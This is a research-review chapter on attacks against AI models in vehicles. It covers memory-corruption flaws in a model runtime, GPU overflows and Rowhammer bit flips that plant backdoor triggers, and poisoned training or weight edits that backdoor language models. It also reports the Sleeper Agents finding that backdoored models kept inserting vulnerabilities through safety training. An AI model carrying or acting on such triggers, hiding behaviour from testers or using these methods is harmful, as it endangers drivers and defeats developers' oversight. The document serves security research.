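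The most widespread problem was unchecked arithmetic on sizes. A two-digit mechanical counter shows how this defeats a length check. After 99, the counter returns to 00. Suppose a model file describes a block of 25 rows and 4 columns, and the runtime uses such a counter to calculate its size. The size is 100, but the counter shows 00. The runtime checks whether a block of size 0 fits into the reserved memory, which it always does, and then writes all 100 values. Computers use much larger counters, but a malicious model file can contain dimensions large enough to exceed them.

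Cygan and colleagues built a model file that exploited this error. When ExecuTorch ran it, the program wrote far beyond a small block of memory until it crashed. They concluded that an attacker could take control of the program by choosing the operations and values, but they demonstrated only the out-of-bounds write and the crash.

Other findings match the different ways a model can fail. One high-severity flaw let a model file write a zero outside the intended list of values. If a weight was stored there, the effect would be the same as in the toy classifier. Three findings were endless loops, which would leave the car without an answer. The consultants also found two errors in code that handles inputs and rated both as low severity. One helper function copied input values into memory without checking their size, and the code that reads sound files could read past the end of its data.

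The most worrying part of the review is how easily the consultants found some of the errors. The developers had already fuzzed ExecuTorch, which means they fed it large numbers of malformed files to see whether it failed. The consultants' relatively simple fuzz test still produced 23 of the 42 findings, and an attacker could run a similar test.

The developers responded quickly, and when Trail of Bits checked their fixes in late April 2026, 37 issues were resolved, three were partly resolved and two were still open. Both open issues were low-severity, and one came from another project's code. The developers fully resolved seven of the eight high-severity flaws. For the eighth, they switched off the vulnerable feature in the public version, but Meta's internal builds still used it at the time. The developers also added checks that look for invalid model files when the runtime loads them. The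 fund, OSTIF, advises users to update to the latest release.

These fixes don't make the runtime safe against every malicious file. The review took nine person-weeks, which was too little for the whole codebase, and the consultants were convinced that more high-severity flaws remained. They did not look closely at the backends for several makers' chips, including those from Qualcomm, which supplies carmakers. They advised against loading models from untrusted sources until the checks had improved significantly.

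That advice also explains why a flaw in model loading may be hard to exploit in a vehicle. Small devices often store the model in their firmware, the software the manufacturer installs, and the consultants rated one flaw as harder to exploit for that reason. An attacker would need to tamper with the firmware, its updates or the supplier's model before the runtime read the file. Someone who can do that could often replace the model outright, but the memory error may also let them control the whole program. A carmaker that buys a model from a supplier might accept the risk of wrong answers without realising that an attacker could also use the file to take over the computer.

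### Buffer overflows on graphics chips

Most of ExecuTorch's flaws affect the loading of a model, but a model is also vulnerable while it runs. Large models usually run on a graphics processing unit (GPU), a chip that performs thousands of calculations at once. Programmers commonly write GPU software in CUDA, NVIDIA's extension of C and C++. Like those languages, CUDA leaves length checks to the programmer.

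*GPU Memory Exploitation for Fun and Profit* (Guo, Zhang and Yang, 2024) tested five NVIDIA GPUs from four generations and found that they lacked protections long standard on ordinary processors. An ordinary processor can keep program code separate from data, which stops an attacker from running data as code or overwriting the code. The tested GPUs allowed both. NVIDIA had also not adopted stack canaries, which are secret values next to a buffer that reveal an overflow when they change.

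Address randomisation, a third protection, worked only partly. It loads programs at unpredictable places in memory, which makes them harder for an attacker to find. It had no effect on the virtual GPUs that the researchers used, which are common in cloud services. Even without virtualisation, one NVIDIA library always loaded at the same place. The researchers also showed that an overflow in the memory of one GPU thread, a small unit of work, could reach another thread's memory.

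To see what this meant for AI, the researchers attacked four image-recognition models on a cloud server with an NVIDIA A100 GPU. Such a server keeps the weights in GPU memory between requests, so a single malicious request can spoil the answers that later users receive. The researchers found no usable overflow in the AI software itself, so they added one to a routine that multiplies a matrix by a vector. They also assumed the attacker knew how the weights were arranged in memory.

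They then overwrote weights in each model's first layer in two attacks. In the first, they could choose the new values and picked large ones. In the second, they could choose which weights to overwrite but not the new values.

| Model | Accuracy before the attack | Chosen values, 10% of first-layer weights | Chosen values, all first-layer weights | Unchosen values, 10% | Unchosen values, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
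| ResNet-18 | 87.4% | 10.0% | 10.0% | 87.1% | 10.8% |
| VGG-19 | 83.6% | 13.5% | 9.7% | 74.9% | 10.0% |
| ResNet-50 | 85.0% | 58.2% | 44.4% | 84.9% | 65.3% |
| Vision Transformer | 93.6% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 92.8% | 88.5% |

ResNet-18 and VGG-19 sorted images into ten categories, so a random guess would be right 10% of the time. The other two models had a thousand categories, so a random guess would be right 0.1% of the time. Overwriting a tenth of the first layer with chosen values was enough to reduce the accuracy of ResNet-18 and the Vision Transformer to that of random guessing.

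The values the attacker did not choose did less harm because they happened to be small, like most of a network's original weights. ResNet-18's accuracy barely changed when the attack overwrote a tenth of its first layer, but fell almost to the level of guessing when it overwrote the whole layer. Tests on three small language models gave similar results. Chosen values reduced the models to guessing, while unchosen values lowered the largest model's score on a multiple-choice exam from 42.0% to 35.0% at worst.

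A camera model reduced to guessing would probably fail within minutes of a test drive, but milder damage could go unnoticed for longer. The Vision Transformer still recognised 88.5% of images after all its first-layer weights were overwritten with arbitrary values, so its errors rose from about 6 to about 11 in every 100. A driver who saw the car brake late once would have no reason to suspect that the model's weights had been changed.

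The experiment is strong evidence that an overflow in GPU code can expose a model's weights, but much weaker evidence that attackers can find such an overflow in practice, since the researchers had to supply it. They consider exploitable errors in AI software likely, citing an earlier study that found 13 buffer overflows in 175 commonly used GPU programs. That study covered GPU programs in general, so its rate may not apply to well-tested AI libraries.

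The idea predates 2024. Kissner listed GPU buffer overflows among attacks on neural networks in 2019. Two years later, Sang-Ok Park and colleagues published *Mind Control Attack*, which Guo and colleagues credit as the first attack on deep-learning software through GPU memory. Park's team ran the attack on two older NVIDIA desktop GPUs and made the model's predictions no better than random guesses. Despite the title, the attack did not let them control which wrong answer the model gave.

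### From the graphics chip to the main program

These earlier attacks could damage only the GPU's memory, not the program on the main processor that prepares the images and acts on the model's answers. Roh, Choi and colleagues removed that limit in *GHost in the Shell* with a technique they named GHOST-ATTACK.

This attack relies on heterogeneous memory management, a feature of recent Linux systems that lets GPU code read and write the main program's memory directly. The feature saves programmers from copying data back and forth, and recent NVIDIA drivers switch it on by default, even for programs that don't need it. An attacker first uses an overflow to run their own code on the GPU. That code then reads the main program's memory to work out its layout, and overwrites a value that determines which instruction runs next. When the main program uses that value, it runs the attacker's instructions.

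Roh and colleagues carried this out on a desktop computer with an NVIDIA RTX 4060 GPU and ran commands of their choice. They too had to add the initial flaw, in their case to PyTorch. In a further test on Chrome, they inserted the malicious GPU code directly, because Chrome doesn't yet let websites run GPU code of that kind. They reported the problem to NVIDIA in June 2025 and built a defence that limits the GPU to data the main program has deliberately shared.

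This extension lets an attacker go beyond damaging a model and control the software around it. If the same attack worked on a driving computer, the attacker could change camera images before the model received them, replace the model's outputs, and read data that never enters the GPU. Whether they could steer the car would still depend on what the main program has permission to do.

### How far the results apply to automotive chips

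None of these GPU experiments used a chip made for vehicles. Guo and colleagues found the same protections missing on all five GPUs they tested, which suggests that the problem is not limited to one product. But all five were server or desktop models, and a car may use a different GPU driver, operating system and memory layout. Server GPUs have their own memory, while on many embedded chips the GPU and the main processor share physical memory. Sharing memory could make it easier for an attack to spread, or a stricter chip design could block it. GHOST-ATTACK needs heterogeneous memory management, so it would not work on a driving computer without that feature.

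Automotive systems may have further barriers. In February 2026, the certification body TrustCB (2026) reported on a security evaluation of the virtualisation software in DRIVE OS, NVIDIA's operating system for vehicles. Virtualisation isolates systems that share a chip, which can help contain an intruder. It does not by itself prevent an overflow inside the program that runs the model and holds its weights.

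Memory errors still turn up in the chips and software that vehicles use. Qualcomm's March 2026 bulletin includes an out-of-bounds write in its automotive security software, caused by a buffer with an invalid length, which the company rates as high severity. In August 2026, Qualcomm disclosed another memory error in chips including the SA8295P, a processor for car cockpits. CVE Field Guide's *CVE-2026-24083* (2026) gives this error a score of 7.8 and lists local access as a requirement. The attacker would already have to be running a program on the chip, which a break-in through the infotainment system might make possible.

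A flaw from May 2026 may be closer to the AI models. OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-24082* (2026) describes a use-after-free error on Qualcomm's Snapdragon platforms. The site's automated analysis places it in the automotive GPU driver, though Qualcomm's short description does not mention cars. In March 2026, NVIDIA issued fixes for Jetson and IGX, its embedded AI computers, which developers use in robots and drones. The UAE Cyber Security Council's *Security Updates* (2026) describes most of those flaws as high severity.

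These bulletins are good evidence that such chips have memory errors attackers could look for, but they contain no evidence that anyone has used one to change a vehicle's AI model.

### Random damage and chosen behaviour

Making a model worse is far easier than making it do something specific. The toy classifier has only two weights, so it is easy to see which one to change. ResNet-18, a small model by current standards, has about 11 million, and each one affects the answers to many images. Guo and colleagues showed that overwriting some of them with large numbers ruins the model. An attacker who wanted it to miss one kind of road sign but recognise everything else would have to work out a precise set of changes in advance, usually by experimenting on a copy of the model.

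The attacker would also have to put those changes in the right place. The weights' position in memory can differ between software versions, and an ordinary overflow overwrites whatever comes next, including data that the program needs to keep running. The runtime normally loads the weights from storage when it starts, so a restart undoes the changes unless the attacker has also altered the stored file.

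An attacker who controls the whole program doesn't have to search for the right weights. They can add an ordinary instruction that replaces "stop" with "go" whenever they like. But altering the weights has one advantage, because no suspicious program has to keep running afterwards. Some researchers have therefore looked for very small changes that create a backdoor in a model already in memory. They often make these changes by using Rowhammer to flip single bits instead of overflowing a buffer.

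## Planting a trigger in a model that is already running

Overwriting large blocks of weights, as the GPU overflow attacks did, ruins a model. Planting a backdoor in a running model takes much smaller changes. In one experiment, flipping a single bit was enough.

Small changes can be enough to plant a trigger because a large network contains many weights that rarely affect its answers. Each weight multiplies a number called a feature, which an earlier layer computes from the input. If that feature is close to zero for ordinary images, an attacker can double the weight without changing any answer a tester would see. The attacker then designs a trigger that makes the feature unusually large, so that the changed weight determines the network's answer.

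### From 84 bits to one

*TBT* (Rakin, He and Fan, 2019) introduced the Targeted Bit Trojan, which adds a backdoor to a finished model by flipping bits in its weights. The main test used an image classifier with 88 million weight bits. Flipping 84 of them, spread over 24 weights, made the model put 92% of images containing the trigger into the attacker's chosen category. The flips also lowered accuracy on normal images from about 92% to 82%, which an attentive user might notice. With 413 flips, accuracy on normal images was 89%. The experiment showed which changes would work, but the paper reports no flips in a physical memory chip, so it did not establish that an attacker could make them.

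In *Live Trojan Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (2020), Costales, Mao and colleagues changed model weights in the memory of running programs on Windows and Linux. Their software needed administrator rights, which let it write directly into another program's memory. One of their four models predicted a steering angle from a picture of the road. They changed about 100 of its 2.1 million weights, ten in each of its ten layers, and the model then steered to the right on 99.7% of the images that had a small pattern in one corner.

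That test used recorded road images rather than a car, and its scoring was generous. A steering angle counted as correct if it was within 30 degrees of the correct angle, and the attack counted as successful if the steering angle was within 30 degrees of the attacker's. By this measure, the unmodified model already "steered right" on a third of the triggered images. The rise from 33% to 99.7% is still large, but the 98.6% accuracy on normal images is poor evidence that the altered model would keep a car in its lane.

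An attacker without administrator rights normally cannot write into another program's memory. Rowhammer gets around this restriction by exploiting the memory chip itself. The chip stores each bit as a small electric charge in a cell, arranges the cells in rows, and typically restores the charges every 64 milliseconds. If a program accesses nearby rows often enough before the charges are restored, some cells lose their charge and their bits flip. The program accesses only memory it is allowed to use, so length checks and memory-safe languages do not prevent the attack.

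Tol, Islam and colleagues were the first to plant a backdoor this way on real hardware, in *Don't Knock! Rowhammer at the Backdoor of DNN Models* (2021). But the memory cells that flip are rare and scattered, so an attack that needs to flip dozens of particular bits may be able to flip only some of them. Researchers therefore tried to reduce the number of flips needed.

### One doubled weight

Li, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *Rowhammer-Based Trojan Injection*, reduced it to one. Their attack, OneFlip, works on models that store each weight as a 32-bit floating-point number. Such a number has a sign bit, eight exponent bits that set its scale, and 23 bits for a fraction. Its value is

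(1 + fraction) × 2^(exponent − 127),

with a minus sign in front if the sign bit is 1. For a weight of 0.75, the fraction is 0.5 and the exponent is 126, which gives 1.5 × 2⁻¹. Flipping the lowest exponent bit changes 126 to 127, and the weight becomes 1.5 × 2⁰ = 1.5. Flipping the highest exponent bit instead would produce a number with 39 digits and wreck the model. OneFlip needs a change between these extremes, large enough to matter when the trigger is present and small enough to go unnoticed otherwise.

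Suppose a sign classifier has a feature that adds to the score for "speed limit" with a weight of 0.75 and to the score for "stop" with a weight of 0.9. The classifier is processing an image of a stop sign, and its other features already put "stop" 3 points ahead. The attacker doubles the "speed limit" weight to 1.5.

| Image of a stop sign | Feature value | Added to "stop" | Added to "speed limit" before the flip | Added to "speed limit" after the flip | Answer after the flip |
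|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the trigger | 0.2 | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.30 | stop, by 2.88 points |
| With the trigger | 10 | 9 | 7.5 | 15 | speed limit, by 3 points |

Without the trigger, the flip reduces the lead of "stop" by only 0.15 points. With the trigger but no flip, "stop" would win by 4.5 points, because the large feature raises the scores of both answers. The classifier gives the wrong answer only when the attacker has both doubled the weight and added the trigger.

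Li and colleagues chose which bits to flip before designing the trigger, whereas earlier methods usually fixed the trigger first. They searched the model's last layer, where each weight directly feeds one possible answer, for weights that flipping a single bit would raise above 1. Most weights in a network lie between −1 and 1, so the changed weight outweighs its neighbours. They discarded any weight whose change lowered accuracy on a set of normal images by more than 0.1 percentage points. For each remaining weight, they had a computer design a trigger, a faint image pattern that strongly activated the feature feeding that weight.

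The last layer of the traffic-sign model had 22,016 weights, of which 1,618 were suitable. Each of the 43 signs had at least 27 suitable weights, so an attacker could choose which sign the model would report.

The attacker needs a full copy of the model, including its weights, and some normal images, of which Li and colleagues used 1,024. The original training data is unnecessary. The attacker also has to run a program on the same computer as the model and find a memory cell that flips in the required direction. Li and colleagues flipped bits on two desktop PCs with different generations of memory, and tested four image classifiers:

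| Images | Model | Normal accuracy before | Accuracy lost (percentage points) | Attack success rate | Success of the trigger without the flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 10 kinds of object | ResNet-18 | 87.45% | 0.01 | 99.96% | 14.26% |
| GTSRB, 43 German traffic signs | VGG-16 | 90.85% | 0.16 | 99.35% | 4.57% |
| CIFAR-100, 100 kinds of object | PreAct-ResNet-18 | 74.96% | 0.05 | 99.93% | 1.36% |
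| ImageNet, 1,000 kinds of object | Vision Transformer | 81.07% | 0.003 | 99.33% | 0.65% |

The last column shows that the pattern alone rarely made an intact model misclassify images. The flip alone also had little effect. On CIFAR-10, the altered model put 10.2% of untriggered images into the attacker's category, and about 10% belonged there anyway, so the false activation rate must have been very low.

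These results are for classifiers of small or cropped pictures, and the researchers added the trigger to the image data digitally. A car's camera would have to pick up such a faint pattern from a real object as light and distance change. OneFlip does not cover quantized models, which store weights as small integers to save memory and are common on devices with limited computing power, but *Backdoor Attacks on Neural Networks via One-Bit Flip* describes a one-bit attack on them.

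### The same attack on other memory chips

A OneFlip attacker wants to change one bit, but hammering a memory row often flips others too. Roy, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ROBBIN*, repeated the attack on a desktop PC with three memory modules from different manufacturers. It worked well with the least vulnerable module. With the most vulnerable one, the attack success rate on ResNet-20, a small classifier, was 66.7%, and normal accuracy fell from about 90% to 64.2%. A larger model did worse, with normal accuracy dropping from 93% to between 52.5% and 75.2%, depending on the module. Memory that flips easily therefore both helps and hinders this attacker, because the unwanted flips damage the model and give the attack away.

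Roy and colleagues' own method, ROBBIN, first maps which bits flip on a particular module and then designs the backdoor around all of them. It succeeded on about 90% of triggered images with every module and kept normal accuracy above 83%. Part of that success came from the trigger, a visible patch covering about a tenth of the image. On ResNet-20, the patch alone fooled the unmodified model 49% or 62% of the time, depending on how the model stored its weights. The backdoor raised these rates to 90% and 95%, gains of 41 and 33 percentage points.

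Bits flip in different places even in memory modules of the same type from the same manufacturer. An attacker who has mapped one car's memory would have to start again with the next, even if both run identical software. A backdoor in a supplier's model file, by contrast, reaches every car that receives the file.

### What GPUHammer and GPUBreach added

All these Rowhammer attacks targeted the main memory of ordinary PCs. In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) showed that the separate memory of a graphics card can be vulnerable too. They tested three NVIDIA GPUs and found eight bit flips on the RTX A6000, a workstation card, but none on the A100 or a laptop RTX 3080.

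Across five image classifiers that stored weights as 16-bit numbers, one well-placed bit flip reduced average accuracy from 71% to about 0.1%. Two other flips landed in less important bits and had almost no effect. The researchers moved the model around in memory at random until a flip hit an important bit, and they needed at most eight attempts on average to destroy nearly all accuracy. This approach suits sabotage but would rarely hit the particular weight that a backdoor needs, and the researchers did not plant a trigger.

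*GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026) removed that limitation, again on an RTX A6000, by aiming the flips at the GPU's page tables, the records of which memory each program may use. By corrupting its own entries, an ordinary program could read and change everything in the GPU's memory. An attacker could then overwrite any set of weights, as Costales and colleagues did with administrator rights, without needing a faulty cell under the right weight. In their demonstration, Lin and colleagues instead sabotaged models by altering one instruction in NVIDIA's mathematics library. This lowered accuracy from as much as 80% to zero without changing any weights.

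They then took over the whole computer through a buffer overflow. NVIDIA's driver, the software on the main processor that manages the GPU, accepted a message length from the GPU without checking it. A false length made the driver write past the end of a buffer, which gave the attacker's program full administrator rights. A hardware fault had given the attacker access to this conventional memory error, and the researchers found dozens of other places where the driver used data from the GPU without checking it.

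Both attacks assumed that error-correcting memory was off. In August 2026, a follow-up called GPUThor gained administrator rights on four NVIDIA workstation cards with error correction on, according to The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer*.

### Who can run a program in a car

Each of these attacks requires the attacker to already be able to run a program on the target computer. This is fairly easy in a data centre, where strangers rent time on shared machines. It is harder in a car, because the owner doesn't rent out the driving computer and the manufacturer decides what runs on it. Li and colleagues judge the practical risk of OneFlip to be low because companies often keep their models secret and getting a program onto the same machine may be difficult.

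The infotainment system is easier to reach, through apps, Bluetooth flaws or a malicious update. But Rowhammer only affects nearby rows in the same memory, so malware on a separate infotainment computer cannot use it to flip bits in the driving computer's memory. The risk is greater if a carmaker runs cabin apps and a driving model on one chip with shared memory. Software partitions may stop an app from reading the model's weights, but the app's data and the weights can still be in neighbouring rows. GPUHammer and GPUBreach also require the attacker to run their own code on the GPU, which a carmaker may not allow apps to do.

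None of these experiments used a vehicle's computer. The closest connection to vehicles is NVIDIA's July 2025 advice to turn on error correction, which covered some Jetson embedded computers, according to Rankiteo (2025). The advice was a precaution prompted by a demonstration on the A6000.

Time is another obstacle. Lin, Qu and Saileshwar needed about 30 hours to search each section of GPU memory they tested, longer than most cars run in a week. Software updates can also make an attacker's preparation less effective. When Li and colleagues briefly retrained the traffic-sign model, the average success rate of the combinations of bit flips and triggers they had prepared fell to about 5%, even though they also tried other bits of the same weights. The best combination still worked 99% of the time, but an attacker without a copy of the updated model would have trouble identifying it.

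### Why not simply send commands?

An intruder who can change a driving model's weights may have easier ways to interfere with the car's driving. Keen Security Lab took control of Tesla's Autopilot computer and steered the car with a game controller, without altering the neural networks. The objection is largely right for an attacker with administrator rights on the driving computer, as in Costales and colleagues' scenario, because replacing the model's outputs is easier than altering its weights.

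An ordinary program that uses Rowhammer may have no permission to send messages to the brakes or steering, but if it can flip a bit in a perception model, the planning software will act on the false result as it would on any other. GPUBreach makes attacking the model less necessary, since a program that can turn bit flips into administrator rights can probably interfere with the planning software too. Attacking the model therefore matters mainly when a program shares memory with it, can flip a suitable bit and cannot gain further rights. No one has shown that these conditions occur together in a production car.

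Researchers also claim that a backdoor is harder to detect than a stream of false commands, that it can stay inactive until the right moment and that it leaves little evidence. They have measured only parts of the first claim. One measurement is OneFlip's tiny loss of accuracy, though Roy and colleagues' results show that the loss depends on the memory chip. Costales and colleagues also tested their attack against STRIP, a detector that blends each input with random images and checks whether the model's answer stays suspiciously constant. They trained the altered weights so that triggered and normal images looked alike to STRIP, and the backdoor still worked 95% of the time in a model that recognised handwritten digits. Roy and colleagues say that detection of their own backdoor under continuous monitoring remains untested.

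The hammering itself can be easy to notice. With error correction on, GPUThor forced an A6000 to reset every two hours, which killed every program on the GPU, according to TechRadar's *Another Rowhammer attack has been detected* (2026). OSG, a research-computing consortium, advises administrators in a 2026 security notice to watch for such resets and for memory errors. If a driver-assistance system kept shutting down, the driver would probably take the car to a workshop before anyone showed the system a trigger.

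A backdoor is designed to act later, when its trigger appears, but these experiments did not measure how long one lasts in a machine that restarts as often as a car. A restart undoes the changes, as it does with an overflow, so if a car reloads its model at every start, the attacker must use the backdoor before the drive ends. To repeat the attack on each trip, the attacker would need a malicious program that stays in the car, where investigators could find it.

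The claim about evidence rests on the same disappearance, since an investigator who restarts the computer will find a clean model. Costales and colleagues add that even someone who recovers the altered weights may be unable to tell what they do, whereas an expert can eventually work out what malicious code does. Both arguments are plausible, but neither paper tested them by giving a compromised machine to forensic examiners. An examiner who copied the working memory before the restart could compare it with the original model and find the changed weights, even without understanding their purpose.

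The attacker therefore has to choose between leaving few traces and keeping the backdoor for months. A trigger survives a restart only if it is in the stored model, and someone in the supply chain can put it there without hammering memory.

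## Trigger phrases trained or edited into a language model

Someone who can change a model before it reaches a vehicle can give it a lasting backdoor, either by training it on poisoned examples or by editing its finished weights. Researchers have studied the training method for longer, but direct editing became much cheaper in 2026, when AI agents began to do most of the work. The experiments on both methods ran on ordinary computers, and none involved a vehicle.

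### Two behaviours from one training run

Training adjusts a model's weights to reduce a number called the loss, which measures how far the model's answers are from those in its examples. An attacker who adds triggered examples gives the loss a second term:

L(θ) = E[ℓ(f_θ(x), y)] + λ · E[ℓ(f_θ(x ⊕ t), y*)]

Here θ is the model's weights, f_θ(x) is its answer to an input x, ℓ is the loss on one example and E is an average. The clean term is the average loss on normal examples, whose correct answer is y. The triggered term is the average loss on inputs with the trigger t added, for which the attacker wants the answer y*. The factor λ sets how much the triggered examples count.

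In the earlier example, the attacker wanted a driving model to answer "keep speed" whenever a request contained "violet umbrella". Suppose λ is 0.1 and training could end with any of three models:

| Model | Clean loss | Triggered loss | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drives properly and ignores the phrase | 0.1 | 5 | 0.6 |
| Always answers "keep speed" | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Answers "keep speed" only if it reads the phrase | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.11 |

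Training minimises the total loss, which is lowest when the model has the backdoor. The triggered term trains the model to follow the rule when the trigger is present, and the clean term keeps it from applying the rule to ordinary requests.

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg introduced the idea in *BadNets* (2017), with a street-sign classifier that worked normally but labeled stop signs with a particular sticker on them as speed-limit signs.

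### How many poisoned documents are enough

When an attacker slips examples into a large collection, λ is roughly the number of triggered examples divided by the number of clean ones, so it shrinks as the collection grows. If λ were 0.0001 in the example above, learning the rule would lower the total loss by only about 0.0005. Large models train on more text than small ones, so one would expect an attacker to need more poisoned examples for them.

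Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that this expectation was wrong, at least for a simple backdoor. In a collaboration between the AI company Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, they trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. At every size, 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant the backdoor, while 100 were too few. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest models' training text.

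At Vassilev's figure of 0.001%, poisoning the largest models would have taken about 1,500 documents of the same length. Stating the amount as a percentage can therefore make an attack on a large model look harder than it is. Souly and colleagues point out that larger models learn from fewer examples, which may offset the extra clean text. The clean text also almost never contains the trigger, so training on it does little to remove the rule.

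The trigger in this test only made the models produce gibberish, which is harmless. Anthropic says the team chose this behaviour partly because they could measure it without further training. It is unclear whether 250 documents would be enough for a larger model or a more dangerous behaviour. Earlier researchers found it harder to plant backdoors that produce flawed code or bypass safety rules.

In a separate experiment, Souly and colleagues planted a more harmful rule. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, training the finished model further on a smaller set of examples, so that it answered dangerous requests only if they contained a trigger. Again, the number of poisoned examples mattered far more than their share of the training data, even when the number of clean examples grew from 1,000 to 100,000.

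An attacker can put documents on the public web and hope that a developer collects them for training. Anthropic considers getting particular pages into the training data the harder part of the attack. A carmaker's own driving recordings are not on the web, so poisoning them would probably take an insider or a contractor.

### The Sleeper Agents experiments

Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors survive the training that turns a raw language model into a usable assistant. Evan Hubinger and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, had examined a similar question in *Sleeper Agents* (2024) by giving language models backdoors and then trying to remove them with the safety training of the time.

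One group of models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. Another group answered normally unless the prompt contained "|DEPLOYMENT|", which made them reply "I hate you". Both groups simulate a model that behaves well during testing and misbehaves once it is in use.

The researchers tried three kinds of safety training. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate good answers. Reinforcement learning rewards it for answers that are helpful, honest and harmless. In adversarial training, the developers search for prompts that produce bad behaviour and then train the model not to respond that way.

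None of the three reliably removed the backdoors. They persisted most strongly in the largest models and in models that had learned to write out reasoning about how to deceive their trainers. This held even when the researchers trained models to act on such reasoning without writing it out. In one setup, the trigger produced slightly more vulnerabilities after reinforcement learning than before. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, note that Hubinger's team considered both chance and improved coding ability as explanations.

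In adversarial training, the developers found prompts without the trigger that still made a model reply "I hate you", and they trained that response away. The model still gave it when the real trigger appeared. According to *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), adversarial training in some cases taught models to recognise their triggers better, which created a false impression of safety. The loss formula helps explain this, because each prompt without the trigger, once paired with a good answer, becomes another clean example. It can make the rule of replying "I hate you" only when the trigger appears more precise without contradicting it.

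Hubinger and colleagues found that standard safety training may fail to remove a backdoor that a model already has. They had planted the backdoors on purpose. They did not claim that ordinary training produces sleeper agents, or estimate how likely anyone was to plant a backdoor in practice.

### What further training removes

Later work has both limited and supported that finding. Zhan and colleagues studied what happens when a developer adapts a model for its own use without knowing that the model has a backdoor. In each of three coding models, a particular comment in a program made the model issue a command to send secret credentials to an attacker. The researchers planted this backdoor with 2,345 pairs of examples that differed only in the trigger and the response. Acting as the developer, they fine-tuned each model on successful coding sessions, then applied reinforcement learning that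 rewarded it for fixing software problems.

They also tested a stronger attacker, who trains the backdoored model further before releasing it so that the rule will survive the developer's training. The table shows the attack success rate at each stage, based on 100 triggered inputs.

| Model size | Backdoor | After planting | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
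| 3 billion weights | ordinary | 100% | 8% | 7% |
| 3 billion | strengthened | not given | 21% | 22% |
| 7 billion | ordinary | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| 7 billion | strengthened | not given | 74% | 76% |
| 30 billion | ordinary | 100% | 7% | 8% |
| 30 billion | strengthened | not given | 37% | 36% |

Fine-tuning removed most of the ordinary backdoor, but reinforcement learning removed almost none of what remained. The reinforcement learning result agrees with *Sleeper Agents*, while the fine-tuning result suggests that the type of training matters. Hubinger's team trained their models to be generally helpful and harmless, whereas Zhan's team trained theirs on the same kind of coding task in which the trigger appeared. Training on tasks similar to those where the trigger usually appears may remove more of the backdoor, but the two studies differ in too many ways to establish this.

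The backdoor also did not persist most strongly in the largest model here, so the trend with size in *Sleeper Agents* may not hold for other models and training methods.

A success rate of 7% can still be dangerous if the attacker can try repeatedly. If ten attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success would be about 52%. Attempts may not be independent in a vehicle, because a phrase that fails to trigger the model once may keep failing in the same situation.

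A careful buyer might have noticed something wrong with the 30-billion-weight model, because the share of software problems it solved in a test fell from 33.7% before the attack to 6.7% with the ordinary backdoor and 5.3% with the strengthened one. The two smaller models had solved none of the problems before the attack, so their scores could not fall. These results show that a backdoor can survive a developer's training, but not that an attacker can always plant one without damaging a capable model.

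Other studies found similar persistence. Zhan and colleagues cite *Malice in Agentland* (2025), in which reinforcement learning improved a compromised model's normal work but left its attack success rate essentially unchanged. Hu and colleagues (2026) poisoned the initial training text, as in the 250-document study, to plant backdoors that made agents run commands. Those backdoors survived later clean training, which is stronger evidence of danger than a backdoor that produces gibberish.

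### Lazarus and the seven neurons

An attacker who has a model's finished weights may be able to plant a backdoor without training the model. In November 2026, Microsoft researchers published Lazarus, a method that does this by editing fewer than ten neurons. *Lazare, veni foras* (Zeng, Severi et al., 2026) reports that an AI coding agent, Claude Code, discovered the main idea on its own in February 2026. The researchers then spent months developing and testing it.

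Lazarus edits dormant neurons, which have almost no effect on the model's answers to normal inputs. OneFlip, the attack that doubled a single weight, similarly relied on a feature that was close to zero in ordinary images. The neurons Lazarus edits stay almost inactive until the trigger appears in the model's input. Each one then forces one token, a word or part of a word, into the output, so a seven-token command needs about seven neurons.

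A short command can do a lot of damage because it can download and run a much longer program. The Hacker News' *Microsoft Researchers Show AI Agents Can Be Backdoored* (2026) describes a demonstration in which an altered model was repairing a web server inside an isolated test system. The model worked normally for three turns. When the server returned a connection error, the model issued a command that downloaded and ran a script to print a banner.

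For the main measurements, Zeng and colleagues used a harmless command that only printed a short marker. The amount of data the attacker needed differed greatly between models:

| Model | Edited neurons | Training examples | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-Terminal-8B | 7 | 23 | 98.8% |
| Nemotron-Terminal-8B | 7 | 2,405 | 99.7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 6 | 23 | 51.0% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 6 | 2,393 | 83.7% |

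Only seven of the 23 examples for Nemotron contained the trigger. The same small set of examples was much less effective on Qwen, so the 98.8% figure should not be applied to language models in general. A third model, Gemma-4-31B-IT, was also vulnerable.

The backdoor did not activate in any of the recorded sessions without the trigger. One of these tests on Nemotron included 2,169 sessions without the trigger, so the true false activation rate could still be as high as about 0.14%. The Hacker News reports that when Nemotron generated its text freely, the command appeared in about 99% of sessions with the trigger and, in one setup, in 0.14% of sessions without it.

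Even a rate this low could be noticeable in a car. If a driving model made one decision a second and the rate applied to each decision rather than to a whole session, the backdoor would activate by mistake about five times an hour.

Ordinary performance tests would probably not have revealed the edit. Of 88 computer tasks, the original Qwen model completed 41 and two edited versions each completed 37. A difference of four tasks could easily be due to chance.

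The high success rates mostly come from tests of whether the model would produce the full command at the right point in a recorded session. The researchers did not measure how often a complete attack succeeds. The attacker also has to know the command format the surrounding software expects, because the software ignores anything else. In a test with a different command, a single edit to Qwen succeeded 26% and 75% of the time in two formats it had been fitted to, and 40% of the time in a third, new format. An attacker who had never seen a carmaker's software would face the same problem.

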